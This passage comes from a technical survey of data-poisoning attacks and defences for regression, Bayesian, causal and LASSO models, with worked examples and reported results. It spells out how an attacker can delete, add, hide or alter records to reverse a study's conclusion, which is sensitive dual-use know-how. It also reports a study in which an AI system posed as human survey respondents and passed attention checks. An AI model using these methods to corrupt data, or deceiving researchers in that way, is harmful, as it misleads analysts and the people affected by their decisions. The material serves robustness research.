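The gradient shows how the record would change the coefficients if it could. To do real damage, false records need large gradients that point in roughly the same direction. SEVER fits the model, subtracts the average gradient from each $g_i$, and finds the direction $v$ along which the results vary most. The outlier score is

$$\tau_i = \big((g_i-\bar g)^\top v\big)^2$$

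The analyst removes the records with the highest scores, refits and repeats. In the surveyor's data, with distances measured from their average, the false sale scores about 8,000 and the genuine sale at 4 km scores about 2,900. SEVER therefore removes the false sale, and the next fit is exact.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on a drug-discovery dataset with 410 features and 3,084 training records. They added false records that pulled a ridge model's coefficients towards zero but did not stand out by residual or by distance from the other records. With 10% false records, SEVER's test error was 1.42, compared with 1.23 for the clean model and between 1.51 and 2.33 for the alternatives. Most of the alternatives did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly deleted genuine records and so increased the share of false ones.

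SEVER's improvement over the best alternative is modest, and it relied on the true poisoning rate, which an analyst would not know. In each of four rounds, it removed a share of records equal to half that rate, so it deleted about twice as many records as the attacker had added. However, its error stayed fairly low even when the researchers tuned the attack against SEVER itself, a harder test than TRIM faced.

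### Using a few records the analyst can trust

No filter can resolve the example with 20 genuine and 20 false sales at 4 km from the data alone, since the false prices look more consistent than the real ones. One verified sale at 4 km would settle it. DUTI, a method that Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, developed for this purpose, looks for the smallest set of corrections to the training responses that makes the refitted model agree with a few verified records. For regression, it chooses corrections $\delta_i$ to minimize

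$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}c_j\,\big(\tilde y_j-f(\tilde x_j)\big)^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i+\delta_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i|$$

where $f$ is the model refitted to the corrected responses and $n$ here counts all the training records. The first sum measures disagreement with the $m$ trusted records, weighted by the analyst's confidence $c_j$ in each. The second requires the corrected data to be consistent with the model, and the third works like a LASSO penalty, leaving most responses uncorrected. An expert then inspects the records that DUTI wants to correct, starting with those that it flags under the strongest penalty.

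The trusted records don't have to be a random sample or numerous enough to fit a model, but they must cover the parts of the data the attacker has tampered with. A verified sale at 1 km wouldn't expose false sales at 4 km. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for wrong responses, though they say it is straightforward to extend to wrong features.

### False records that look ordinary

In their study of January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues express the attacker's trade-off between damage and detection as a single objective:

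$$\max\;\;\kappa\cdot\text{damage}-(1-\kappa)\cdot\text{risk of detection}$$

Damage is the MSE on clean validation records, and the researchers rescale damage and detection risk so that neither dominates. With $\kappa=1$ the attacker ignores detection, and with $\kappa=0.1$ detection matters most. Detection risk depends on how far each false record lies from the regression line for the clean data. For a single false record, the risk is lowest at one standard deviation of the clean residuals above or below the line, where many clean records also lie.

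A false record that close to the line can't do much harm alone. If a fifth of the records lie one standard deviation above the line and their features resemble those of the other records, the fitted line rises by 0.2 standard deviations and the MSE on new records by only 4%. The attacker can do more harm by choosing extreme features, which this measure of risk does not account for, or by corrupting more records. The study covers poisoning rates up to 45%, well above the usual 20%.

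The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. The table describes the four datasets. The last two columns show how many trusted records DUTI received and how many groups, by the formula above, Proda would need at a poisoning rate of 20%.

| Dataset | Training records | Features | Trusted records | Groups Proda needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | 8 | 256 |
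| Energy use of appliances | 9,868 | 16 | 296 | 510 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | 48 | 7,400 |
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 | 101 | 5 billion |

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measure each defence by the percentage by which it reduces the error of the undefended model. A negative figure means that the analyst would have done better without it. For linear regression, they report the following:

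- Huber regression did poorly on every dataset except the appliance data.
- TRIM, SEVER and Proda mostly worked at low poisoning rates and got worse as the rate rose.
- Even against the attack that ignored detection, some defences helped only below a rate of about 15% and did harm above it.
- Against the stealthiest attack, most defences did worse than none.
- DUTI did well except on the Boston data, where it had only eight trusted records for a model with 14 coefficients.

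On neural networks, the loan results were worse overall, and several defences again increased the error.

The settings explain part of this, because TRIM, SEVER and Proda don't estimate the poisoning rate and the researchers set them to reject 40% of the records at every rate. At a true rate of 5%, at least 35 of every 40 rejected records must be genuine. On the Boston data, estimating 14 coefficients from 253 records adds about 6% to the error, and deleting 40% of the records at random would raise that to about 9%. Deleting the records with the largest residuals can do more harm, because it also removes unusual but genuine houses. The filter may therefore do more damage than a stealthy attack that raises the error by only a few per cent. The study's Proda results are not a fair test of the method, because the researchers used groups of five records to save time, and five records can't determine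 14 coefficients, let alone 89.

TRIM can fail at high poisoning rates even when it is given the exact number of false records. In an artificial example with one feature, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that it began to miss some false records at a poisoning rate of about 24%. They suggest that the false records had by then moved the fitted line so far that genuine records had the larger residuals.

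### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence called BayesClean, which doesn't require an estimate of the poisoning rate. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance

$$\sigma^2(x)=s^2+x^\top\Sigma\,x$$

Here $s^2$ is the estimated noise in the responses and $\Sigma$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. BayesClean fits this model once to all the data and keeps the records whose responses lie within a fixed number of standard deviations of the predicted mean. False records that conflict with the genuine ones increase the estimated noise, so the band widens automatically. (The paper's pseudocode compares $|y|$ with $|\mu+c\,\sigma|$, which would reject some records that match their predictions exactly. This is presumably a misprint for $|y-\mu|\le c\,\sigma$.)

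BayesClean performed about as well as the other defences at low poisoning rates. It beat most of them once false records made up more than 20% to 30% of the data, including when the attacker tried to avoid detection. In the artificial example, it filtered out the false records when they made up 30% of the data.

It is less clear that modelling uncertainty is the reason. With thousands of records and a few dozen features, the second term of the variance is usually tiny, so the band has nearly the same width everywhere. BayesClean then resembles a residual filter that runs once. Where the second term matters, it widens the band for records with unusual features, even though these records have the most leverage.

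The band is also very narrow. In the experiments, the researchers rejected every record more than half a standard deviation from its prediction, which would be about 62% of the data if the residuals were normally distributed. BayesClean may do better than TRIM at a poisoning rate of 45% partly because TRIM could reject only 40% of the data. The stealthiest false records lie about one standard deviation from the genuine line, so this cutoff can catch many of them. An attacker who knew the cutoff could place the records closer to the line, though each would then do less damage. The study didn't test this.

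### What theory guarantees for a given share of false records

For linear regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a version of SEVER recovers the coefficients with an error proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ when an attacker replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of the records with anything at all:

$$\lVert\hat w-w^*\rVert_2 = O(\sqrt{\varepsilon})$$

The theorem assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the noise is independent with a variance of 1, and that the features have a variance of at most 1 in every direction and bounded fourth moments. (The fourth moment is the average fourth power, which is large when a feature occasionally takes extreme values.) The error bound doesn't grow with the number of features, whereas simple outlier removal tolerates a smaller share of false records as features are added.

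The square root arises because data with limited variance can still contain some extreme values. If an analyst knows only that a quantity has a variance of about 1, then 1% of its values could lie 10 standard deviations from the centre without any tampering. An attacker who places 1% of the records there moves the average by 0.1, which is $\sqrt{0.01}$, and the analyst can't detect it. If 20% of the records are poisoned, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is about 0.45, and the error bound is this figure times an unspecified constant, so the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that methods with a smaller error need either stronger assumptions, such as normally distributed data, or a very large amount of computation.

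Nonparametric regression, which estimates a curve or surface without assuming a formula for it, is more exposed because each prediction depends mainly on nearby records. Suppose an analyst predicts each house price from the median price of similar houses, and an attacker adds 10 false sales to 1,000 genuine ones. If the attacker gives all 10 the same description, they outnumber the similar genuine sales wherever there are fewer than 10. The attacker can then control the prediction for such houses with about 1% of the whole dataset, even though the median tolerates almost half of its inputs being false.

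The analyst can limit the influence of false sales by using larger neighbourhoods, but then has to average over less similar houses. If the features are spread evenly, a neighbourhood with 1% of the genuine sales covers 1% of the feature's range when there is one feature, 10% of each feature's range when there are two, and 63% when there are ten. A robust method of this kind can therefore protect every prediction only if there are few features or the true surface is nearly flat. The average error over all houses is easier to protect, since 10 false sales can't outnumber the genuine ones in every neighbourhood.

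### Whether ordinary datasets meet the assumptions

The theorem for SEVER requires on the order of $d^5/\varepsilon^2$ records, where $d$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the share of false records. Ignoring the unknown constant, a 10% share would require about 37 million records for the Boston data, which has 13 features and 253 training records. The drug-discovery data would need about a million billion. These numbers are sufficient, but fewer records may be enough. SEVER worked on the drug-discovery data with far fewer, though the proof doesn't explain why.

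Tables with categorical columns also fit the fourth-moment assumption poorly. If a category contains 1% of the records, the column marking membership in it has a fourth moment of about 98 after rescaling to a variance of 1, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Jagielski and colleagues' housing data has fewer than two training records per column, so many of its categories must be rare. An attacker would need only a handful of false sales to outnumber the genuine ones in such a category, and a filter that keeps the majority pattern would then keep the attacker's.

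SEVER also relies on the genuine gradients not varying too much in any one direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that this held in their datasets, but they warn that real data often vary strongly in a few directions. That variation can mask false records or cause the filter to remove genuine ones.

Jagielski and colleagues tested a robust regression method whose guarantee holds only when features are uncorrelated, have equal variance and have no heavy tails. On their real datasets, which did not meet these assumptions, the method's MSE was up to 63,087 times that of the undefended model.

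## Reversing a study's conclusion by removing or adding a few records

Filters such as TRIM look for false records. If an attacker only removes genuine records before the analyst sees the data, the remaining records are all true and the filter can't detect the attack. Many studies also base their conclusion on the sign and statistical significance of a single estimate, such as the effect of a loan programme on profits. An estimate is usually considered significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. An attacker who can change the estimate's sign or significance doesn't need to damage the rest of the model.

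### The most influential 1%

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask how much an estimate can change if an analyst drops the small share of records, such as 1%, that affects it most. They were thinking of honest studies, where surveyors fail to find some households, others refuse to answer, and a policy based on the results will apply to different people in a different year. A result that depends on a handful of households may not hold for those people.

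Checking every subset is impractical even for small studies. There are over a billion ways to drop 4 records from 400, so rerunning a one-second analysis for each would take 33 years. For 16 records out of 16,500, *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* estimates that the search would take more than $10^{46}$ years.

Broderick and colleagues instead give each record a weight, which is 1 if the analyst keeps the record and 0 if not. They then calculate how fast the estimate changes as each weight moves away from 1. This rate is the record's influence score, $\psi_n$. For a least-squares coefficient $\hat\beta_j$, the score and the approximate effect of dropping a set $S$ are

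$$\psi_n = a^\top x_n\,\big(y_n-x_n^\top\hat\beta\big),\qquad \hat\beta_{j,-S}\approx\hat\beta_j-\sum_{n\in S}\psi_n$$

where $a$ is the $j$-th column of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$, as in the attacks on a single coefficient. A record scores highly if it has both a large residual and unusual features. To lower the coefficient, the analyst sorts the records and drops those with the largest scores, and to raise it, those with the most negative scores. The whole procedure takes one fit, one quick calculation per record and a sort. It also works for many other estimators, including maximum likelihood.

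The analyst should then refit the model without the chosen records. If the conclusion reverses, the result is fragile, even if the approximation was rough. If it doesn't, another set of the same size might still reverse it.

### Microcredit and Medicaid

Broderick and colleagues examined a randomized trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. Access to loans appeared to lower business profits by $4.55 per fortnight (adjusted for local prices), but the estimate was not statistically significant (standard error $5.88). The scores predicted that dropping one particular household would raise the estimate by $4.95, and refitting without that household gave +$0.40. Refitting without 15 chosen households gave +$7.03 with a standard error of $2.55, a statistically significant gain in profits.

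The single household accounts for about 70% of the sum of squared influence scores, which roughly equals the squared standard error. Removing it cut the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19. But the original estimate was also less than one standard error from zero, so nobody should have relied on its sign. It is more worrying that removing 0.09% of the sample changed the result to a significant gain.

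Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, revisited this trial and six others on microcredit, the smallest with 961 observations. Removing one observation reverses the sign of the estimated effect in two of the seven trials, and removing 15 is enough to reverse it in all seven.

Removing a few records can also reverse some precise estimates. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon, Broderick and colleagues found that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse the sign of the effect on certain health outcomes, even where the estimate was many standard errors from zero. In data on a cash-transfer programme, trimming outliers from the outcomes didn't necessarily make the results less sensitive. Other results they examined held even after 5% or even 10% of the data was removed.

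### Why a large sample doesn't guarantee robustness

Let $\Delta$ be the change needed to reverse the conclusion, which Broderick and colleagues call the signal. The noise $\hat\sigma_\psi$ is the standard error multiplied by $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of records, so it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. By their approximation, dropping a share $\alpha$ of the records can reverse the conclusion if

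$$\frac{\Delta}{\hat\sigma_\psi}\;\le\;T_\alpha$$

$T_\alpha$ depends on the shape of the distribution of influence scores, but it cannot exceed $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$. For $\alpha=1\%$, that limit is about 0.1, and a normal distribution gives 0.0266. Fragility therefore depends mostly on the ratio of signal to noise. In a regression with one feature, the noise is approximately the standard deviation of the residuals divided by that of the feature, so a weak effect on a highly variable outcome is fragile.

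The standard error divides the same noise by $\sqrt N$, so it can be tiny even in a fragile study. Assuming normally distributed scores, the table shows how many standard errors from zero an estimate can be and still change sign when someone drops the worst 1% of the records.

| Records in the study | Records dropped | Distance from zero that dropping them can erase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.8 standard errors |
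| 5,000 | 50 | 1.9 standard errors |
| 16,500 | 165 | 3.4 standard errors |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 8.4 standard errors |

With about 5,400 records, the 1% test is as strict as the usual significance test, and in larger studies it is stricter. Broderick and colleagues also show that a finding of "no significant effect" always becomes fragile once the sample is large enough, because a small shift in the estimate in either direction can make it significant.

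These results hold the share of dropped records fixed, but more data does protect against an attacker who can delete only a fixed number of records. Deleting ten records can move the estimate by 0.8 standard errors in a study of 1,000, but by only about 0.13 in a study of 100,000.

### Fragile results can be true

An obvious objection is that any result looks weak once the best evidence for it is deleted. Broderick and colleagues' own simulations support this objection. They generated 5,000 records at a time from a correctly specified linear model with a true coefficient of 0.5 and no outliers. When the noise was high enough, dropping less than 1% of the records reversed the sign of the estimated coefficient, which had been correct.

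Deleting chosen records can also move an estimate much further than losing records at random. In the study of 100,000 records above, losing a random 1% would typically move the estimate by a tenth of a standard error, while losing the 1% that matter most to the estimate would move it about 84 times as far.

Broderick and colleagues suggest treating fragile results as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations, rather than discarding them. That seems reasonable, but how much weight to give the warning depends on why records might be missing. If the households that lost money on their loans moved away before the final survey, the missing records resemble a set chosen to change the result much more than a random one. If someone with an interest in the result controls the data, the worst case is the relevant one.

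### Sets that the ranking misses

The influence score assumes that dropping a record leaves the spread of the features unchanged. For a model with one feature and no constant, Konrad and Kuschnig give the exact effect of dropping a set $S$:

$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2}$$

where $r_i$ is a record's residual in the full fit. The approximation divides by the sum over all the records, including the dropped ones. It therefore understates the effect of dropping records with extreme features, sometimes badly.

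In the earlier one-feature example, the genuine records gave a coefficient of 1, and adding one false record at (10, −10) changed it to −0.82. The false record has a small residual after refitting, so the estimate based on its influence score is that dropping the record would raise the coefficient only to −0.65. Dropping it actually restores the coefficient to 1. For least squares, calculating the exact effect of each single deletion solves this problem with little extra computation.

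Calculating the exact effect of deleting each record individually isn't enough if the attacker splits the record in two. Two records at (7.07, −7.07) have the same effect on the coefficient as one at (10, −10), but dropping either one raises it by only 0.15. Adding the two effects predicts a coefficient of −0.52, which is still negative, while actually dropping both records brings it back to 1. This is the same masking that defeats Cook's distance. Konrad and Kuschnig use the term joint influence for effects that appear only when several records are removed together.

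A greedy search handles this example. It drops the most influential record, refits the model, recalculates all the effects and repeats. Once the first of the two false records is gone, the second becomes very influential. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* tested whether several methods could detect when dropping less than 1% of the records in a least-squares regression would reverse a coefficient's sign. Only a simple greedy search passed every test. The methods that add up separate effects failed on realistic datasets, such as those with one extreme record with a small residual or a small clump of records far from the rest. Some elaborate optimization methods also failed, and could take far longer to run.

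Konrad and Kuschnig are less satisfied with greedy search because it can't restore a record it has dropped. In their five-point example, greedy search first drops the point that is most influential on its own. It then can't reach the best set of three to drop, which consists of the other points at the left of the plot and whose removal makes the line flat.

Their alternative finds the best set of $k$ records exactly. To lower the coefficient as far as possible:

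1. Choose the $k$ records with the largest values of $x_i r_i$.
2. Calculate the exact drop in the coefficient, $\eta$, from removing them.
3. Give every record a new score of $x_i r_i+\eta x_i^2$, and choose the $k$ records with the highest scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set stops changing.

The extra term accounts for the spread lost when a record is removed. The search took at most six rounds in the timing tests, and picking 100,000 records out of a million took less than 0.2 seconds. Its results matched those of an exhaustive search in every small simulated dataset. If the model has other features, the method first subtracts their estimated effects and keeps those adjustments fixed, so refitting the whole model after the deletions could give a somewhat different answer.

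The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Konrad and Kuschnig found that on real data greedy search usually came close to the largest possible change, even when it picked different records. The clearest exception was a microcredit trial in Mongolia, where greedy search fell behind when lowering the estimated effect and never caught up. Greedy search is probably good enough to detect that a result is fragile, but the exact method is better for identifying the responsible records or showing that no set of a given size could change the result more.

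Konrad and Kuschnig warn that an influential set may contain errors but may also reflect a real subgroup or discovery, so finding one doesn't justify deleting it. They also acknowledge that an attacker could use the method to choose which records to remove.

### Deleting records to change a Bayesian decision

Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, design such attacks for Bayesian models. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution $\pi(\theta)$ for the unknown quantities $\theta$ and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The attacker deletes or duplicates records, which gives record $i$ a weight $w_i$ of 0, 1 or more:

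$$\pi_w(\theta\mid X)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n \pi(X_i\mid\theta)^{w_i}$$

The attacker knows the data, the prior and the model, and has a budget for the total number of deletions and extra copies. The goal might be to move the posterior average of some quantity $h(\theta)$, such as one coefficient, to a chosen value. The average changes with each weight at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[h(\theta)]}{\partial w_i}=\mathrm{Cov}\big(h(\theta),\,\log\pi(X_i\mid\theta)\big)$$

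This is the Bayesian counterpart of an influence score. An attacker can estimate it from random draws of $\theta$, which Bayesian software already produces. An attacker who calculates the scores once and deletes the top-scoring records is essentially using Broderick and colleagues' ranking for a different purpose. Stronger attacks recalculate the scores as the posterior changes.

Naveiro and colleagues tested deleting records from a survey of soil zinc at 152 sites along the river Meuse. In the full data, frequently flooded sites had more zinc, with a coefficient on flooding of 0.42 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.66). A regulator might cite such a finding to restrict building on flood-prone land. In one of the most effective runs, deleting 20 sites cut the coefficient to 0.05 (−0.21 to 0.30). The deleted sites were spread along the river and included both frequently and rarely flooded land, not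 just the obvious outliers. Ranking the sites only once didn't bring the coefficient to zero even with 40 deletions, because the scores became less accurate as deletions changed the posterior.

Deleting 20 sites removes 13% of the survey, which somebody would probably notice. In a second test, the attacker needed far fewer deletions. This test used radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota and an imaginary regulator deciding whether a new home in Lake County needs work to reduce radon. The work costs 2,000, and the regulator orders it if the expected health cost of doing nothing is higher. On the full data that cost was 2,188, so the regulator would order the work. The attacker, who in this test also knew the regulator's costs, deleted seven homes (0.76% of the data), none of them in Lake County. This lowered the expected cost to 1,976, so the regulator would no longer order the work.

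Records from other counties matter because the model assumes that counties resemble each other and uses all of them to estimate each one. This usually improves predictions where a county has few measurements, but it also means checking Lake County's own records wouldn't reveal the attack. The researchers chose Lake County because the original decision was fairly close, and they set the costs themselves. In this test, seven deletions shifted the expected cost by about 10%, which would change only decisions already near the threshold.

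### Hiding true values from a causal model

An attacker who can't delete whole records may still be able to leave some entries blank. *Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) considers data from sensors that sign each record cryptographically, so that nobody can alter a value or add a false record unnoticed. The attacker holds the complete data and decides which values to pass on.

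The attack targets causal structure learning, which uses a table of variables to infer a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The attacker hides some values in the table to try to remove one real arrow from the graph. Analysts usually assume that values are missing at random, meaning that the chance that a value is missing depends only on values they can see. The attack breaks this assumption by choosing which values to hide based on the values themselves.

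Suppose 100 homes fall into four groups. Forty are near a station and expensive, 40 are far away and cheap, 10 are near and cheap, and 10 are far away and expensive. The attacker wants location and price to look unrelated, which they will if all four groups appear to be the same size. So the attacker gives the analyst the location and price of every home in the two small groups but only 10 homes in each large group, and blanks out both values for the other 60. The analyst sees only true values but finds no relationship between location and price.

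In general, the attacker reveals a record with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{p_{\text{false}}(x)}{p_{\text{true}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{false}}$ is the distribution the data would have without the arrow. The visible values then look like a sample from that false distribution. The price is a lot of missing data when the real relationship is strong. If the groups in the example had 30, 20, 20 and 30 homes, the attacker would have to hide only 20 of the 100.

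Koyuncu and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose which values to hide, with a penalty for hiding too many. They compared both attacks with hiding the same amount of data at random. The table gives the share of trials in which the target arrow disappeared. The ranges cover different learning methods and starting points, which the attacker doesn't control.

| Data | Entries hidden | Chosen blanks | Random blanks |
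|---|---|---|---|
| 3 simulated variables, 1,000 records | 27% | 100% | 0% |
| 6 simulated variables, 50,000 records | about 23% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| 11 cell-signalling variables, 853 records | 13.9% | 70–100% | 15–100% |

The first result is clear. In the second, the attack always succeeded against one learning method but rarely or never against methods based on statistical tests of independence. Blanking values at random also sometimes removed the arrow.

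In the most realistic test, which used cell-signalling data, chosen blanks removed the arrow more often than random ones for all but one of the learning methods. For that method, random blanks also removed the arrow every time, so the attack's 100% success rate is not evidence that choosing the blanks helped. The arrow came from a graph that an algorithm had estimated from the complete data, and that graph already had 12 differences from the accepted one. The attack also usually changed arrows that the attacker had meant to leave alone.

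All the missing entries were in three columns, which were about half empty. That may not raise suspicion in medical records or long-running surveys, where gaps are common, but an analyst working with data from signed sensors would probably ask why so much was missing from those columns.

### Adding records to a treatment-effect study

Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, studies the opposite power. Hospitals or other contributors pool their records, and an attacker can add plausible ones but can't change or remove any. The analyst estimates the average effect of a treatment without a randomized trial, using a standard method that gives each person the score

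$$\varphi=\mu_1(x)-\mu_0(x)+\frac{A}{e(x)}\big(y-\mu_1(x)\big)-\frac{1-A}{1-e(x)}\big(y-\mu_0(x)\big)$$

and averages the scores. Here $A$ is 1 for people who had the treatment and 0 for the rest, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the predicted outcomes with and without it, and $e(x)$ is the estimated probability that a person with features $x$ has it. The method is "doubly robust", meaning that it gives the right answer in large samples if either the outcome predictions or the probabilities are correct.

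An attacker can exploit the division by $e(x)$. Suppose the treatment is quitting smoking, the outcome is weight gain, and only 2% of people with a certain profile quit. A false record of someone with that profile who quit and gained 10 kg less than predicted gets a score about 500 kg below normal. In a study of 1,566 people, this one record lowers the estimated average effect by 0.32 kg.

Kim's attacker knows the fitted model and picks from a fixed catalogue of plausible records. In the experiments, each catalogue entry copies a real person's features, marks them as treated or untreated, and sets the outcome near the edge of the usual range, at the 1st or 99th percentile of deviations from the prediction. The attacker can use each person's profile only once, and the analyst can set further limits per contributor or per site.

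If the analyst doesn't refit the predictions and probabilities, finding the worst additions is easy. Each record shifts the total by its own score regardless of the others, so the attacker sorts the catalogue by score and takes the highest-scoring records that the limits allow. Kim proves that this is optimal when the limits are nested, such as limits on contributors within limits on sites.

Refitting the model usually weakens the attack. In simulations with 5% added records, the estimate moved by 2.25 with the model held fixed but by 0.51 after refitting. Kim therefore also ranks records by an influence score that includes their effect on the refitted model, and reruns the whole analysis to measure the actual change.

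For the real smoking data, the original estimate was that giving up smoking adds 3.40 kg over ten years, with a standard error of 0.44 kg. After refitting, the worst additions had these effects:

| Added records | Largest downward shift | Largest upward shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (16 records) | 1.34 kg | 1.48 kg |
| 2% (about 31) | 2.02 kg | 2.22 kg |
| 5% (about 78) | about 3.36 kg | not reported |

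Even adding 78 records didn't reverse the sign, though it reduced the estimate to 0.04 kg. Making the result non-significant takes a shift of about 2.5 kg if the standard error stays the same, so an attacker would need to add between 2% and 5%. These figures depend on the catalogue, and an attacker who could invent new profiles or more extreme outcomes might need fewer records.

A study is far more vulnerable when some kinds of people almost always or almost never receive the treatment. In simulations with 1,500 records and a true effect of 0.5, adding 1% more records, chosen to shift the estimate, moved it by a median of 0.11 when treated and untreated people were similar and by 1.76 when they differed greatly. Adding random records had almost no effect. Double robustness didn't prevent the damage because it protects against a wrong model, not false records.

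An analyst can limit any record's weight by capping $1/e(x)$ and $1/(1-e(x))$. In the simulations with the least similar groups, a cap of 3 cut the typical error under attack from 1.37 to 0.23. The benefit was much smaller on the smoking data, where a cap of 5 reduced the shift caused by 16 records to between 1.12 and 1.21 kg. Kim also derives a guaranteed limit on the shift after refitting, but it was typically over 10,000 times the actual shift, so it is useless for planning.

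Limits on contributors reduced the shift by only 9% in a simulated network of eight sites, but they cut the largest number of false records from any one contributor from five to one, so an attacker would have to control more accounts. This helps only if the analyst can tell contributors apart, which is difficult in an anonymous online survey. Sean Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI system that answers surveys while posing as a person, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. That figure measures only whether fabricated respondents get past the screening. Their influence on an estimated effect would depend on their answers and on how many the survey accepted.

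## Making variable selection pick the wrong variables

A study's conclusion can be a list of variables, such as the genes that predict a disease. Analysts often produce such lists with LASSO, which drops every variable whose coefficient it sets to zero. An attacker can change the list by making a zero coefficient nonzero, or the reverse, which may take only a very small change in the data.

### How LASSO decides

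Written with the total squared error, LASSO solves

$$\min_\beta\;\lVert y-X\beta\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

If the features are uncorrelated and each column of $X$ has length 1, LASSO treats each feature separately. It moves the least-squares coefficient $b_j$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and stops at zero:

$$\hat\beta_j=\mathrm{sign}(b_j)\,\max\big(|b_j|-\lambda/2,\;0\big)$$

Suppose $\lambda=2$, so the threshold is 1, and the least-squares coefficients are 1.1 for floor area and 0.9 for garden size. LASSO keeps floor area, with a coefficient of 0.1, and drops garden size. An attacker subtracts 0.2 times the floor-area column from the prices and adds 0.2 times the garden-size column. This change has a length of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. The least-squares coefficients become 0.9 and 1.1, and LASSO selects only garden size.

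Anyone reading the least-squares coefficients would conclude both times that the two features matter about equally. LASSO's training error is also the same before and after, so checking it would not reveal the change.

This attack is cheap because both coefficients start close to the threshold. With uncorrelated features, removing a least-squares coefficient of 5 would take a change of length 4. Correlated features offer much less protection. *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (2012) gives the general rule, which in the notation above is

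$$|x_j^\top r|=\lambda/2\ \text{ if } \hat\beta_j\neq0,\qquad |x_j^\top r|\le\lambda/2\ \text{ otherwise}$$

where $r=y-X\hat\beta$ contains the residuals. A feature therefore gets in only if it matches what the other features leave unexplained.

If floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.95, and their products with the price column, $x_j^\top y$, are 2.03 and 1.97, LASSO gives area a coefficient of 1.03. The remaining product for rooms is 1.97 − 0.95 × 1.03 = 0.99, just below the threshold of 1, so LASSO drops rooms. A change of length 0.38 to the price column is enough to swap the two products, and LASSO then gives rooms a coefficient of 1.03 and drops area. If the features were uncorrelated, just removing a coefficient of 1.03, without selecting another feature in its place, would take a change of length 1.03.

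### Finding the change by gradient descent

Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, consider an attacker who sees the whole dataset and can alter the responses, the features or both, within a norm budget. The attacker sorts the coefficients into a set $S$ to suppress, a set $E$ to promote and a set $U$ to leave alone, and minimizes

$$\tfrac12\Big[\sum_{i\in S}s_i\,\hat\beta_i^2\;-\;\sum_{i\in E}|e_i|\,\hat\beta_i^2\;+\;\sum_{i\in U}\mu_i\,(\hat\beta_i-\beta_{0,i})^2\Big]$$

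where $\beta_0$ contains the original coefficients and the weights $s_i$, $e_i$ and $\mu_i$ express the attacker's priorities. Keeping the coefficients in $U$ still makes the attack harder to notice.

This is another two-level problem, but the usual method of tracing a change through the refit fails because it requires the fitting conditions to be differentiable. The LASSO penalty has no derivative at zero, where most of the coefficients are. Also, raising garden size's least-squares coefficient from 0.90 to 0.95 leaves its LASSO coefficient at zero, so an attacker using gradients would have no direction to follow.

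Li and colleagues replace each $|\beta_i|$ with a new variable $u_i$ and add a term that keeps $\beta_i$ between $-u_i$ and $u_i$:

$$\min_{\beta,u}\;\lVert y-X\beta\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i u_i-\frac1t\sum_i\log\big(u_i^2-\beta_i^2\big)$$

As $t$ grows, the solution approaches the LASSO solution, but for any finite $t$ it varies smoothly with the data. With $t=100$, garden size gets a coefficient of 0.035 instead of zero, and this rises to 0.048 when its least-squares coefficient goes from 0.90 to 0.95. The derivative with respect to the responses is

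$$\frac{\partial\hat\beta}{\partial y}=(X^\top X+D)^{-1}X^\top,\qquad D_{ii}=\frac{1}{t\,(u_i^2+\hat\beta_i^2)}$$

For a coefficient near zero, $D_{ii}$ is large and the derivative is small, but the attacker can still use it for projected gradient descent, refitting the model after each step.

### How large the changes have to be

Li's dissertation measures the budgets on simulated data with 30 records and 50 features. The attacker alters either the responses or the features, but not both, and tries to keep the other coefficients unchanged. The table gives the size of the change as a share of the length of the original responses or features.

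| Goal | Altering responses | Altering features |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the largest coefficient (2.1) | 60% | 12% |
| Remove the smallest selected coefficient (−0.3) | 9% | 1% |
| Raise a zero coefficient to 0.5 (average of eight) | 22% | 3.5% |

A gradient search may miss the smallest change that works, so the true minimum could be lower. Write access to the features clearly helps an attacker more here than access to the responses, and removing a strong variable by altering the responses takes a very conspicuous change.

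The best-known test in the paper uses 60 samples of gasoline, with octane rating as the response and light measurements at 401 wavelengths as the features. Measurements at neighbouring wavelengths are highly correlated. Li and colleagues trained LASSO on 80% of the samples. They tried to suppress two important wavelengths, preserve two others and promote the rest. The attack achieved the first two aims and made LASSO select two wavelengths it had originally dropped. R-squared on the test samples fell from 0.979 to 0.694.

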